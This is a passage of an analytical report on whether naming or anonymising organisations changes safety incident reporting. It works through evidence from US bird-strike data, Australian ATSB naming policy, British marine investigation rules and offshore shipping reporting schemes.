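The prosecution was also public, so the controllers may have feared embarrassment as well as a conviction, but nobody had opened the agency's incident reports to the press as Denmark had done with its own in 1997. Hiding the employer's name would have done little for the three controllers, because the authorities already knew who they were. They needed protection from prosecution, and Denmark was then the only European country that had changed its law to provide it.

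### The European rules today

In 2003 the European Union adopted a directive on mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting, which Denmark applied from 2005. Regulation 376/2014 replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015. Aviation staff must now report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and organisations must report these to the national authority within 72 hours of learning about them.

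Authorities and organisations must keep the details of these reports confidential and may use them only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to assign blame or liability. National databases may not record personal details. Authorities may not normally take action over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report, and employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

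In 2020 the Danish parliament extended Danish immunity to reports made under EU rules. It also removed the rules on publication from the aviation act and let the transport minister set them. The EU regulation still requires every member state to publish a safety review at least once a year, using aggregated and anonymised data, and allows member states to publish anonymised individual reports.

Anonymising a report here means removing personal details and anything else that could identify the reporter or a third party, including the name of the organisation involved. The national authority still knows which organisation submitted the report and can ask it for further analysis.

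## US bird-strike records published with names in 2009

In April 2009 the FAA published its full database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, including the names of airports and airlines, which it had withheld since 1990. A month earlier it had warned that airports and airlines might report less if they were named. Reports rose after the release, whereas in Denmark they had halved after disclosure. US reporting was voluntary and carried no penalty before and after the release, so the American case isolates the effect of naming organisations better than the Danish one. However, birds had brought down an airliner in New York three months earlier, and the publicity from that crash also encouraged people to report.

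### From Flight 1549 to publication

Pilots, air traffic controllers, airline staff and airport workers report to the FAA when an aircraft hits a bird, deer or other animal. The Department of Agriculture edits the reports and manages the database. The FAA recalled in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) that when it began collecting these data in 1990, it assured the people who sent reports that it would not make their submissions public. It published national totals without naming the airports or airlines involved.

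The records were incomplete despite this secrecy. In 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, cited the FAA's estimate that it received reports of less than 20% of strikes. The board asked the FAA to make reporting compulsory, and the FAA refused. In a comment quoted in AviationPros' *FAA Makes Public its Airplane-bird Strike Data* (2009), aviation consultant Paul Eschenfelder said that a government and industry group writing engine standards in 2004 had found the database too incomplete to use and had paid Boeing to compile a better one.

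On 15 January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese after taking off from LaGuardia, lost power in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. All 155 people survived. Within days the Associated Press requested the FAA's bird-strike database under the Freedom of Information Act. FAA officials promised on 18 February to hand it over within days, according to HeraldNet's *FAA wants to keep bird strike records confidential*. On 19 March the agency instead proposed an order that would exempt the database from disclosure.

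The FAA was more worried about organisations than individuals. Airports differ in their surroundings and in how thoroughly they report, so it expected misleading comparisons between them, and it feared that airports and airlines would participate less if the public got the wrong impression of them. It offered little evidence for this. Reports had more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2007, while the names were secret, but the FAA itself attributed this mainly to greater awareness, more flights and more wildlife. It gave no example of publicity reducing bird-strike reports.

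The airline pilots' union, the helicopter maker Sikorsky and a national bird-strike committee supported the proposal, according to comments reprinted in Nolan Law Group's *Proposal To Keep Data On Bird Strikes Secret Rebuffed* (2020). The committee argued that the FAA could not risk losing any of the few reports it received, though it also wanted reporting to be compulsory. The airports' association could not agree on a position. Some members feared the public would misread the data, while others pointed out that state and local laws already obliged them to release their own strike records. Publication by the FAA was a smaller change for these airports than for airlines, because it made existing information easier to find.

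The NTSB objected to secrecy because, without names, researchers could not make valid comparisons between airports. The FAA received 47 comments, most of them against secrecy, according to its withdrawal notice, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database* (2009). Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood overruled the FAA, and the full database went online on 24 April. The FAA removed only a small amount of private information, such as personal telephone numbers.

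### Reports in 2009 and afterwards

The FAA received 3,493 reports in the first half of 2009, up 42% from 2,466 in the same months of 2008, according to FlightGlobal (2009). "We thought when the database went public, people might stop reporting," said Mike Begier, who coordinated the Department of Agriculture's airport wildlife programme.

The names were still secret for 113 of the 181 days in that half-year. Every month from January to June had more reports than the same month a year earlier, so the increase began before the release. Begier attributed the increase partly to Flight 1549 and partly to awareness of the database once it was public. If he is right, the release may have encouraged some people to report while discouraging others, and the total shows only the net effect.

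The second half of 2009 is a better test, because the names were public throughout. Reports rose 25% in 2009 as a whole, according to *Airports Reducing Wildlife Strike Risks* (2014), a trade article. Given 7,516 reports in 2008, that implies about 9,400 in 2009. Subtracting the first half of each year leaves about 5,050 reports in the second half of 2008 and 5,900 in the second half of 2009, a rise of about 17%. The calculation is rough, because the counts come from different editions of the database. It suggests that reporting kept growing after the release, but more slowly. Publicity from Flight 1549 may have been fading, or some airports and airlines may have held back reports.

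The longer record shows no fall either. In the table, the 1990 and 2008 figures come from Dolbeer (2009), *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, the 2013 figures from AIN (2015) and the trade article, and the 2024 figures from the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025).

| Year | Reported strikes | Reported strikes with damage | Passenger airports with at least one reported strike |
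|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1,759 | 340 | 234 |
| 2008 | 7,516 | 512 | 333 |
| 2013 | 11,399 | 605 | 379 |
| 2024 | 22,372 | About 900 | 433 |

Some of this growth is due to an increase in the number of birds. The total population of 36 large North American species grew by an estimated 62% between 1990 and 2018. But the average weight of the birds in the reports fell by 64% between 2000 and 2024, which growth in large species cannot explain. The FAA interprets this as a sign that airports and pilots have become better at recording collisions with small birds, which rarely cause damage. Consistent with this, total reports tripled between 2008 and 2024 while reports of damage rose by about three-quarters. Better control of large birds around airports may also have kept the damage figures down.

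Air traffic explains little of the recent growth. Reports rose 14% in 2024, while aircraft movements at passenger airports rose 4%.

The FAA was also making it easier and more worthwhile to report. Just before the release, it announced plans to strengthen bird-strike reporting. It later expanded its outreach, added a mobile form and funded more work at the Smithsonian Institution's laboratory, which identifies birds from their remains. The laboratory handled 787 cases for the FAA in 2008 and 4,478 in 2018, according to Troxell (2019), *The FAA National Wildlife Strike Database*. Some reports are also no longer voluntary. About 9% of those in 2024 came through a mandatory system for air traffic staff. These changes could have outweighed a modest deterrent effect from publishing the names.

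### How Dolbeer estimated the share reported

A later FAA-commissioned study by Richard Dolbeer, who once held Begier's post, estimated that people reported 47% of strikes between 2009 and 2013, up from 42% between 2004 and 2008. According to ISHN's *Planes v. wildlife*, the study credits the agency's outreach for the improvement and says that compulsory reporting is unnecessary.

Dolbeer explained how to calculate such a share in his 2009 study, which covers the years before the release. He chose 27 passenger airports where a biologist had overseen a wildlife programme for at least five years, and assumed that they reported every strike. They reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 aircraft movements (take-offs and landings). He then assumed that every other passenger airport had the same actual strike rate, and treated any shortfall in reported strikes as under-reporting.

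| Group | Share of movements | Reported strikes per 100,000 movements |
|---|---|---|
| 27 benchmark airports | 20% | 29.23 |
| 214 other airports in the same 19 states | 38% | 6.50 |
| 281 airports in the other states | 42% | 7.11 |

Weighting each rate by its share of movements gives a national average of 11.29 reported strikes per 100,000 movements. Dividing this by 29.23 gives a reporting rate of 39%.

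The second assumption is doubtful, since airports may hire biologists because they have more birds. Dolbeer's damage figures suggest that this matters. The benchmark airports reported 1.77 damaging strikes per 100,000 movements, compared with 0.49 at the other airports in the same states, and damaging strikes are harder to overlook than harmless ones. If all these airports reported every damaging strike, and the same proportion of strikes caused damage everywhere, the benchmark airports' actual strike rate would be 3.6 times that of the other 214, which would be reporting about 80% of their strikes. Dolbeer's assumption implies 22%. The true figure could lie anywhere between these, since some airports probably leave out damaging strikes too.

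The first assumption biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because even a diligent airport cannot report strikes that nobody notices. When scientists examined the remains from Flight 1549's engines, they found traces of a songbird and a duck from earlier collisions that nobody had discovered or reported.

The increase from 42% to 47% is small compared with these uncertainties. Dolbeer first estimated the share for 2004–2008 at 39%, and the revision to 42% is more than half as large as the increase that followed. If he kept the same method, the estimate would also miss any improvement in reporting at the benchmark airports. Better reporting there would raise the assumed number of strikes everywhere, so the estimated national share could even fall.

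Comparing the FAA's database with an engine manufacturer's records avoids the assumption that all airports have the same strike rate. The FAA's database contained 128 of the 299 cases (43%) in which the manufacturer recorded an engine swallowing a bird in 1990–1994, and 247 of 297 (83%) in 2004–2008. The apparent reporting rate therefore rose while the names were still secret. The comparison covers only engine strikes, which crews and mechanics are more likely to notice, and the two databases may not be independent, because the Department of Agriculture adds records from other sources to the FAA's. Repeating the comparison for the years after 2009 would test the effect of publishing the names better than counting all reports would.

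### Who gets the blame for a bird strike

A pilot who hits a goose has usually made no mistake, unlike one who descends below an assigned altitude. The airports' association said in its comments on the 2009 proposal that strike reports "do not imply individual accountability". Sikorsky also considered collisions largely random, but concluded that naming operators would needlessly cast aspersions on them and discourage future reports.

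The FAA still removes reporters' names and titles before publication, although it offers no assurance of confidentiality, according to its *Supporting Statement A*, a filing on the reporting form. Danish reporters risked prosecution as well as publicity, which may be why reports fell in Denmark but not in the United States. People may accept publicity for their employer when they are not personally at risk.

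Airports have more to lose than pilots. Federal rules require passenger airports to manage wildlife hazards, and the FAA uses strike reports to check whether they do. Dolbeer also mentions airport operators' growing concern about liability after strikes. Yet airport operations staff now file about 72% of the American reports that come from outside the federal government, even though the FAA will publish their airport's name. Pilots file about 20%.

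An airport also gains less by not reporting a strike than a company does by not reporting an incident that only its staff know about. The pilot, the airline or a controller may report the same strike, and in 2024 the FAA received more than one type of report for 16% of strikes. Reporting takes the airport about five minutes, and it gets a free identification of the bird and evidence to support a request for federal money. The results are weak evidence of whether organisations would report incidents that they could easily conceal or that would reveal a serious failing.

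### Airports with high and low counts

Publishing names can penalise the organisations that report most conscientiously. Soon after the release, National Public Radio used the data to rank the 49 busiest airports, which averaged 19 strikes per 100,000 flight operations. Sacramento had the highest rate, at 66, while LaGuardia, where Flight 1549 had taken off, had 17. Sacramento lies among farmland on a major migration route, so it may well have more birds, but its staff could also have reported a larger share of its strikes. The FAA warned on its website that comparisons between airports or airlines could mislead, according to Scientific American's *Damaging*.

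Reported strike rates already varied widely between organisations when their names were secret. Among the 13 largest airlines, rates for 2004–2008 ranged from 6.31 to 59.82 strikes per 100,000 movements. About 16% of passenger airports had no reported strikes in those five years. Fear of being named by the FAA probably explains little of this variation, because the agency had promised not to name anyone. Limited staff, lack of interest and different routes are more likely explanations.

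After the release, airports had reason to keep their counts low or to lower them by reporting less. The number of passenger airports with at least one reported strike rose from 333 in 2008 to 379 in 2013, which is evidence against a widespread withdrawal from reporting. But a few prominent airports with high counts could have cut their reporting without reversing this rise, because an airport needs only one report a year to be included, and a pilot or airline may have sent it.

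The FAA has tried to make a high strike count a mark of diligence. Since 2014 it has given an annual award for strike reporting, which Orlando International and Mankato Regional won for 2024. The public database could help show whether this offset the embarrassment of a high ranking. A researcher could compare how reporting changed after April 2009 at the highest-ranked airports and at similar airports ranked lower. Counting only reports filed by airport staff would show whether the airports had become less willing to report, even if additional reports from pilots and airlines had kept the total steady.

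## Naming operators and ships in official investigation reports

On 1 July 2017 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents, began naming most of the organisations in its investigation reports. Over the next 12 months it recorded 3.5% more aviation occurrences (accidents and incidents) than in the previous 12. Reporting is compulsory in Australia, so the figures are poor evidence of willingness to report. But they make it very unlikely that naming caused a fall like Denmark's, where reports halved after disclosure. Britain's marine investigators also name ships, but the law limits the use of their reports in court.

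### The new policy and the old one

The ATSB's *Naming organisations in reports* sets out a policy for occurrences from 1 July 2017 onwards. Investigators name all aircraft operators, ship owners, ship management companies, railway operators and regulators, along with other large organisations that contributed substantively. They do not name individuals, operators that are individuals or trade under a person's name, or organisations with only a passive or third-party role. Report titles do not include operators' names. Every organisation involved receives an advance copy of the report and can comment on it.

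In a June 2017 announcement, which the Centre for Aviation reposted as *ATSB updates naming policy* (2017), the ATSB gave two reasons for naming operators. It wanted to follow the recommended practices of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, and to treat aviation, rail and marine investigations alike. ICAO's recommended practices do not cover ships or trains, so the ATSB presumably included shipping companies and railways for consistency. Neither reason concerned reporting. The ATSB did anticipate worries about reputation, and assured operators that naming them implied nothing adverse about them.

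The announcement did not describe the earlier policy, which still applies to older occurrences. That policy evidently left more organisations unnamed, but not all of them. In 2015 the ATSB's chief commissioner publicly named Pel-Air as the operator of a jet that had ditched off Norfolk Island in 2009. The ATSB's *Annual Report 2016–17* (2017) names Jetstar and Virgin Australia Regional Airlines in its accounts of incidents before the change. It also names ships, such as the ferry *Spirit of Tasmania II*, which broke away from its mooring in Melbourne. The ATSB also identified aircraft by their registrations, which anyone can look up in a public register. The new policy therefore exposed companies less than a switch from full anonymity would have. It probably mattered most to small operators that journalists would not have looked up.

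Most reports never lead to a published name, because the ATSB investigates only a small share of the occurrences it hears about and its naming policy covers only those. In 2017–18 it counted 5,673 aviation occurrences and investigated 115 occurrences across all three modes of transport, so at most about 2% of the aviation occurrences could have led to a report that named the operator. The following year it investigated 77. The ATSB is more likely to investigate serious events, but an airline reporting a routine incident had little new reason to fear publicity.

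### Reports before and after July 2017

The policy took effect on the first day of the ATSB's reporting year, so its annual reports make it easy to compare the periods before and after the change. The figures below come from the ATSB's annual reports for 2014–15, 2016–17, 2017–18, 2018–19 and 2020–21. REPCON is the ATSB's voluntary and confidential reporting scheme.

| July to June | Aviation notifications | Aviation occurrences | Marine occurrences | REPCON reports received, all modes | REPCON reports received, aviation |
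|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 15,520 | 5,176 | – | – | – |
| 2016–17 | 17,046 | 5,482 | 136 | 129 | 109 |
| *New policy begins* | | | | | |
| 2017–18 | 15,766 | 5,673 | 159 | 162 | 130 |
| 2018–19 | 16,623 | 6,083 | 192 | 137 | 77 |
| 2020–21 | 10,634 | 4,073 | 294 | 198 | – |

A notification is a call, email or form, and several may concern the same event. ATSB staff discard duplicates and matters that the law does not require anyone to report, then count the rest as occurrences.

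Reported aviation occurrences rose by 11% in the two years after the change, compared with 6% in the two years before it. The later fall, by 2020–21, coincided with the pandemic. If naming had halved the reporting rate, actual events would have had to double within a year to keep the count from falling. With a 20% drop in the reporting rate, events would have had to rise by 29% to produce the first year's figure. With a 5% drop, they would have had to rise by only 9%, which is harder to rule out.

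This is a weak test of willingness because an airline cannot lawfully stay silent about an incident. The law obliges a long list of people to report accidents and serious incidents as soon as reasonably practicable, and to submit a written report on these and lesser incidents within 72 hours. People on the list need not report if they reasonably believe that someone else on it already has. A company that wanted to hide an incident would have to break the law and rely on everyone else on the list to do the same.

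The law affects which incidents are reported. General and recreational aviation accounted for over 90% of accidents between 2010 and 2019, yet three-quarters of the reported incidents involved commercial air transport. In *Aviation Occurrence Statistics 2010 to 2019*, the ATSB attributes this to stricter reporting requirements for commercial operators. But even when reporting is compulsory, some incidents go unreported. The ATSB's *Annual Report 2014-15*, from two years before the naming policy, lists under-reporting among nine safety priorities. Reports of recreational flying incidents grew more than tenfold between 2006 and 2015, which the ATSB attributed to more such flying and better awareness of the rules.

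Notifications fell by 7.5% in the first year of the new policy, even though occurrences rose. Notifications exceeded occurrences by about 11,600 in 2016–17 and 10,100 in 2017–18. Some of this surplus consists of reports that the law did not require, so a loss of goodwill might appear there first. But the surplus in 2014–15 was about 10,300, which suggests that 2016–17 was the unusual year. Fewer duplicates would also reduce the surplus, and the ATSB does not publish separate figures for them.

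Faster processing may also explain part of the recorded rise in occurrences. The ATSB describes its totals for 2016–17 and 2017–18 as those identified "to date". Its average time for processing an aviation notification fell from 43 working days in 2016–17 to 28 and then 21, so its staff had probably classified a larger share of the later years' reports when they compiled the totals.

Shipping companies came under the same policy, and marine occurrences rose from 136 to 192 in two years. Marine reports reach the ATSB through the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, which took on new responsibilities for domestic commercial vessels in July 2018, so some of the later growth may come from changes at that authority. The rail figures are no use for judging the effect of naming, because the ATSB took over rail investigations in Queensland on the same day that it began naming organisations.

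### Did operators hide the most serious incidents?

The ATSB also publishes statistics by calendar year, which *Surge in Fatalities* (Werfelman, 2019) reports as numbers of aircraft involved in each kind of event. The number involved in incidents rose from 5,419 in 2016 to 5,790 in 2017, but the number in serious incidents fell from 291 to 203 and the number in accidents from 229 to 196. At first sight, these figures look worse for the naming policy, because operators who feared publicity might have kept reporting trivial events while concealing the ones most likely to attract an investigation.

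Two details count against this reading. Half of 2017 fell under the old policy. Also, a serious incident is one with a high probability of becoming an accident, which is partly a matter of the ATSB's judgement, so a small change in how its staff classify events could move dozens of them from one category to another. Later revision of the figures does not explain the drop, though, because the ATSB had given the same figure of 291 a year earlier.

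The year 2016 was the exception. The ATSB counted 185 aircraft in serious incidents in 2015, 291 in 2016, 203 in 2017 and 154 in 2019. The low 2019 figure could still reflect concealment, but accidents, which are harder to conceal, numbered 227 in 2015 and 220 in 2019. These totals come from different editions of the statistics, and the latest edition reorganised its categories, so comparisons across years are approximate.

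A better check is whether airlines became less likely to report events that reflected badly on them. Werfelman's table of air transport occurrences separates these from events that were nobody's fault. Cases of operational non-compliance rose from 126 in 2016 to 182 in 2017, problems with aircraft control from 179 to 219, and fuel-related events from 14 to 29. Loading problems fell from 102 to 61, but they had already halved since 2013. Some of the overall growth came from encounters with drones, which rose from 60 to 109. It did not come from increased flying, since activity by the larger airlines fell slightly in 2017. There are only six months of evidence under the new policy, and people outside the airlines may have reported some of these events, but the figures do not suggest that airlines were concealing their mistakes.

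### What REPCON protects

Anyone in the aviation, marine or rail industries, or any passenger, can report a safety concern through REPCON, which operates under the Australian Government's *Transport Safety Investigation (Voluntary and Confidential Reporting Scheme) Regulation 2012*. The ATSB removes the personal details of the reporter and of anyone named in the report, and the reporter must approve the edited text. The ATSB then sends it to the organisation best placed to act, forwards that organisation's reply to the regulator, and publishes the outcome.

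Published REPCON summaries often conceal the organisation as well. In one case from 2018–19, several people complained of fatigue among pilots and a culture in which staff feared punishment for speaking up. The ATSB replaced the names of the operator and the location with placeholders, but the regulator knew which company it was. The operator denied the allegation, and the regulator asked for its pilot rosters and scheduled an on-site inspection. Since 2017 the ATSB has named companies in its investigation reports, but it still withholds many company names from REPCON summaries.

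Aviation reports to REPCON rose by 19% in the first year of the naming policy and fell by 41% in the second. Neither change is good evidence of how naming affects reporting, because the numbers are small and several people may report the same problem. Rail reports almost doubled in the second year, from 29 to 57, although railway companies faced the same policy. The ATSB also rejects most submissions as outside the scheme's criteria. Across all modes, it accepted 43 in 2016–17, 64 in 2017–18 and 63 in 2018–19.

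REPCON measures what individuals do. Most reporters are raising concerns about an organisation, often their employer, and have little reason to mind if the ATSB names it elsewhere. An airline worried about its reputation would not respond by sending fewer REPCON reports. A proper test of organisational willingness would need a count of the incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily before and after July 2017, and Australia has no published count of these.

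### Named ships and the *Ocean Prefect* ruling

The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) names ships in its full investigation reports, but it also publishes an anonymised data set of accidents and short anonymised accounts of their lessons. Seafarers can therefore learn from many incidents without knowing which ship was involved, as they can from voluntary maritime schemes that leave out company and vessel names.

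The MAIB and the ATSB generally leave ships' names in their full investigation reports. Removing them would often achieve little, because port staff, insurers and other crews usually know which ship ran aground and when. The MAIB relies instead on a protection that limits how litigants can use its findings.

Britain set up the Marine Accident Investigation Branch after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, killing 193 people. Its inspectors can compel witnesses to meet them and can exclude lawyers from those meetings. In return, regulations from 2012 make its reports inadmissible in judicial proceedings about liability unless a court gives permission. The court must weigh the interests of justice against likely harm to the current investigation, to future ones or to Britain's relations with other countries.

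The High Court applied these rules in a 2019 case about the *Ocean Prefect*, a British-registered ship that had run aground twice while entering the port of Umm Al Quwain in the United Arab Emirates. Its owners claimed in a London arbitration that the port was unsafe, and wanted the tribunal to consider the MAIB's report, which their expert thought supported them. The charterers and the MAIB objected. A week before the hearing, the owners asked the court for permission to use the report, as the law firm Watson Farley & Williams recounts in *MAIB reports* (2020).

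The owners first argued that they needed no permission because a private arbitration was not a judicial proceeding. Mr Justice Teare held that it was, despite its confidentiality, and refused permission. The MAIB's Chief Inspector had told the court that using the report was likely to make witnesses less candid in future and to impede investigators' access to accident sites. The judge thought this outweighed the benefit to the owners, who could still call their own expert and cross-examine witnesses. Witnesses were also free to describe what they had told the MAIB or to hand over their statements.

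The ruling shows how a court valued candour, but it does not establish how much candour would have been lost. The Chief Inspector predicted a loss, but investigators have an interest in keeping their reports out of litigation. In 2014 the Court of Appeal rejected a similar prediction from Britain's air accident investigators in *Rogers v Hoyle* and allowed the use of one of their reports. The rulings differ partly because the aviation rules restrict investigators' records but not their published reports.

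If the Chief Inspector was right, witnesses in air accidents should have become more guarded after 2014 than witnesses in shipping accidents. The number of witnesses who refuse to volunteer information, or speak only under compulsion, would be a better measure of this than the number of accidents reported, because a company can report an accident promptly and its crew can still tell investigators very little.

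Inadmissibility also differs from anonymity in whom it benefits. The *Ocean Prefect* was still named in the public record, and the case is now known by the ship's name. Inadmissibility did not help the named company either, because the owners wanted to use the report.

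## Shipping: incident reports shared without company or vessel names

The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) is a trade association for companies that do construction and other specialist work at sea. For more than 30 years it has collected reports of failures on offshore vessels and shared them without naming the vessel or the company. It received 71 reports in 2014 and 217 in 2024. IMCA withheld names throughout, so anonymity cannot explain why the number tripled. IMCA says only a small percentage of vessel owners and operators actively report, so removing names is evidently not enough to get most companies to take part.

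### How a report reaches IMCA

Vessels that drill wells, support divers or build wind farms often have to stay in one place without anchoring. In dynamic positioning (DP), a computer controls the vessel's thrusters to hold it in place. If the system fails, the vessel can drift while divers are in the water or a drill pipe connects it to the seabed.

After a failure, the crew fill in IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Report Form* (2025), which runs to seven pages. It covers three kinds of event:

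- A DP incident is a failure that causes a loss of DP capability, such as a blackout in which the vessel drifts off position.
- An undesired event leaves the vessel in position but without a working backup, or otherwise compromises the system.
- An observation is something smaller that is still worth sharing, such as a wrongly labelled circuit breaker.

The crew send the form to the vessel's operating company, which forwards it to IMCA. Reporting is voluntary and open to non-member companies. A report to IMCA therefore reflects a company's decision, whereas NASA's aviation reports mostly reflect decisions by individuals.

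IMCA knows who sent the report, but treats the names of the vessel, client and reporter as highly confidential and removes them before publication. IMCA officials quoted in Maritime Professional's *IMCA Publishes DP Station Keeping Incidents 2009* (2011) and OE Digital's *DP incidents still under-reported* said the company also approved the anonymised text. The company could therefore object if readers could still recognise the vessel. One case from 2025 concerns an offshore supply vessel loading from a drilling rig, a description that fits many of the roughly 1,800 DP vessels in the world.

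IMCA publishes selected cases in bulletins and analyses all the reports in an annual review, according to IMCA's *DP station keeping reporting scheme* (2026).

IMCA is not a regulator and cannot prosecute anyone, so the main risk to a company that reports is commercial. IMCA's *Annual Review 2022* (2023) says that energy companies, which hire the vessels, often base the technical terms of their contracts on IMCA's documents. An IMCA adviser quoted in IMCA (2022) said that following IMCA's guidance would have prevented every DP incident reported for 2021. A contractor that reports an incident may therefore be admitting that it broke its contract. Contractors have good reason to want names removed, but IMCA has no period of named reporting for comparison, so we can't tell how many would have stayed silent if reports had named them.

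### Reports from 2008 to 2025

The figures for 2008, 2009 and 2014 come from the two trade publications, and those for 2018 and 2020 come from articles by Andy Goldsmith, then an IMCA adviser. The rest come from IMCA's announcements, including IMCA (2018), *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024) and *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (2025).

| Year | Reports | Vessels reporting | Companies reporting | DP incidents among the reports |
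|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | – | – | – |
| 2009 | 77 | 46 | – | – |
| 2014 | 71 | 54 | – | 32 |
| 2017 | 98 | About 75 | 33 | Fewer than 20 |
| 2018 | 147 | 100 | – | – |
| 2020 | 144 | 104 | – | 41 |
| 2021 | 150 | 122 | – | – |
| 2023 | 177 | 133 | – | – |
| 2024 | 217 | – | 56 | – |
| 2025, to 18 December | 227 | – | – | 67 |

The tripling depends on starting from 2014, a low year. The 2024 total was not quite double the 2008 total. Reports also fell by 31% between 2008 and 2009, although IMCA was removing names in both years. IMCA said the reason would be hard to determine, but that there might have been fewer incidents, less reporting or both.

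Most of the later growth in reports came from new participants. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of reports and the number of reporting vessels both grew about two and a half times, so the average stayed at 1.3 reports per vessel. The number of companies rose from 33 in 2017 to 56 in 2024, while the average number of reports per company rose from 3.0 to 3.9. The increase in companies is better evidence of willingness to report than the increase in reports, because a single company with an unreliable vessel can raise the total.

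Companies also seem to be reporting more minor events. DP incidents made up 45% of reports in 2014 but about 30% in 2025, according to IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (December 2025). A decline in vessel reliability would probably have increased serious and minor events together. But IMCA has since replaced its third 2014 category, "downtime", with the broader "observation", which may have drawn in events that companies would not previously have thought reportable.

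The share of serious events is hard to interpret, whether it rises or falls. In its *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (2024), IMCA called the rise since 2019 a concerning trend, despite a fall in 2022. Goldsmith interprets a high share as a possible sign that safeguards are failing to stop small faults from becoming incidents, but it could also mean that companies have stopped reporting small faults.

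The number of reported incidents that companies attribute to people has grown much less than the number they attribute to equipment. Companies gave human factors as the underlying cause in 30 reports in 2020 and 35 in 2025, while the total number of reports rose by 83. Crews may have made fewer mistakes relative to other failures. Companies may also be holding back or relabelling reports of human error, since they choose which forms to forward and what cause to enter, and an equipment failure is less embarrassing than an officer's mistake. If so, removing company names has not stopped them.

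### Other explanations for the growth

IMCA began publishing its bulletins in May 2016, and reports rose from 71 in 2014 to 98 in 2017 and 147 in 2018. The timing suggests that feedback helped. Companies could see that IMCA was using their reports, and crews could compare other vessels' failures with their own equipment. Staff in Dekker and Laursen's study likewise said they reported more because reporting made a difference. But IMCA made other changes in the same period, and there is no similar scheme without bulletins to compare it with.

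By 2017 IMCA also let companies that sent at least one report in a year display a certificate on each of their DP vessels, as a reward for taking part. The certificate shows clients that a company shares its failures without revealing what they were. Because one report is enough, certificates could explain why more companies joined but not why the average company sent more reports.

Clients may have pushed contractors towards IMCA. IMCA's *Impact Report 2025* says that every new offshore support company working for Petrobras, Brazil's state-owned oil company, must join the association and have its DP specialist accredited, but IMCA does not mention any client that requires incident reports. Membership growth cannot account for the whole increase in reports, which rose by about 50% between 2021 and 2025. IMCA grew from more than 700 members in 2022 to 839 at the end of 2025, a rise of less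 than 20%.

A larger fleet would also produce more failures. When IMCA published the 2009 figures, its members operated 764 DP vessels. In 2022 it put the world fleet at about 1,800, but that number includes non-members' vessels, so the two counts do not show how fast the fleet grew.

Easier reporting cannot explain much of the rise. IMCA introduced a revised form in 2020, but received slightly fewer reports that year than in 2018. It did not launch online reporting until January 2026 (IMCA, 2026), after most of the growth had happened. Because the launch made reporting easier without changing IMCA's policy on names, a jump in reports for 2026 would suggest that paperwork had been holding companies back, provided that nothing else important changed that year.

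### How many events go unreported?

When IMCA published the 2023 figures, its technical adviser Richard Purser said, "We know of many events that go unreported to IMCA." IMCA has tried to estimate how many from the size of the fleet. In 2021, 122 vessels sent 150 reports, an average of 1.2 each. If all 1,800 vessels in the world had reported at that rate, IMCA would have received about 2,200 reports, and the 150 it did receive would be 7% of that total.

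This comparison exaggerates the gap. IMCA's average includes only vessels that reported at least one event, so it cannot fall below 1, even if most vessels had a trouble-free year.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose that events happen at random, at the same average rate of λ per year on every vessel, and that each vessel reports either all of its events or none. Among vessels with at least one event, the average number is then

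λ / (1 − e^(−λ)).

The observed average of 1.23 gives a λ of about 0.43, or about 770 events across the fleet. IMCA's 150 reports would be about a fifth of these. The true share could be lower, because a vessel that reports one event may not report another. It could be higher if the vessels that reported were the ones that had the most events. Even on the more generous estimate, companies did not report most events, although IMCA had promised not to name them.

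Nearly 200 companies, about half of IMCA's contractor members, gave it injury statistics for 2024, compared with the 56 companies that sent DP reports. Some contractors have no DP vessels, so the gap in willingness is smaller than these numbers suggest. Annual injury totals also reveal less than an account of one failure, and they let a company compare its safety record with others', whereas a DP report takes paperwork and mostly benefits other companies.

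### CHIRP, MARS and ForeSea

Merchant shipping has confidential schemes, but most of their reports come from individuals. CHIRP Maritime, run by a British charity, accepts reports from seafarers, port workers, passengers and the public. It received 330 in 2025, from sectors including container shipping, fishing and superyachts, according to CHIRP's *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles 2025-26* (2026).

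CHIRP refuses anonymous reports because it cannot validate them. Once it has enough information, it deletes the reporter's details from its database, and from its backups within 63 days. After that it can no longer contact the reporter, although the reporter can still contact CHIRP. Staff then remove the names of people, ports and other places before a board of maritime experts discusses the case. CHIRP checks the text again for identifying details before publishing it in a newsletter.

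While investigating, CHIRP may contact the company, the port or the flag state (the country where the ship is registered). It does not reveal who reported, but the authorities learn which ship is involved. In one recent case, crew members reported cockroaches in the food stores and bedding. Their captain had threatened them to keep them quiet, and port inspectors had missed the problem twice. CHIRP contacted the flag state, which contacted the company, and the company arranged to fumigate the ship. The crew said some of them were asleep in their cabins when the fumigation began.

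CHIRP published the case without naming the ship. This spared the company publicity, although the company had not reported anything, but it did little to protect the crew from their captain. As soon as the flag state intervened, the captain would have realised that someone on board had complained, although confidentiality could hide which crew member it was.

CHIRP's intake is therefore a poor measure of companies' willingness to report, though a few reports are better evidence of it. One described an internal audit that found the same navigational failings on every ship in a company's fleet, such as missing anchoring plans and too little use of radar. A company would have good reason not to publish such findings under its own name, but CHIRP does not say whether the company or an employee sent the report.

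In shipping, too, a rising number of reports doesn't necessarily show greater willingness to report. CHIRP's *Annual Digest 2022* (2023) says that reports were increasing every year, but links many of them to pressure on the industry. Promotion also affects the number of reports. CHIRP and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, share a network of more than 50 volunteers who encourage colleagues to report.

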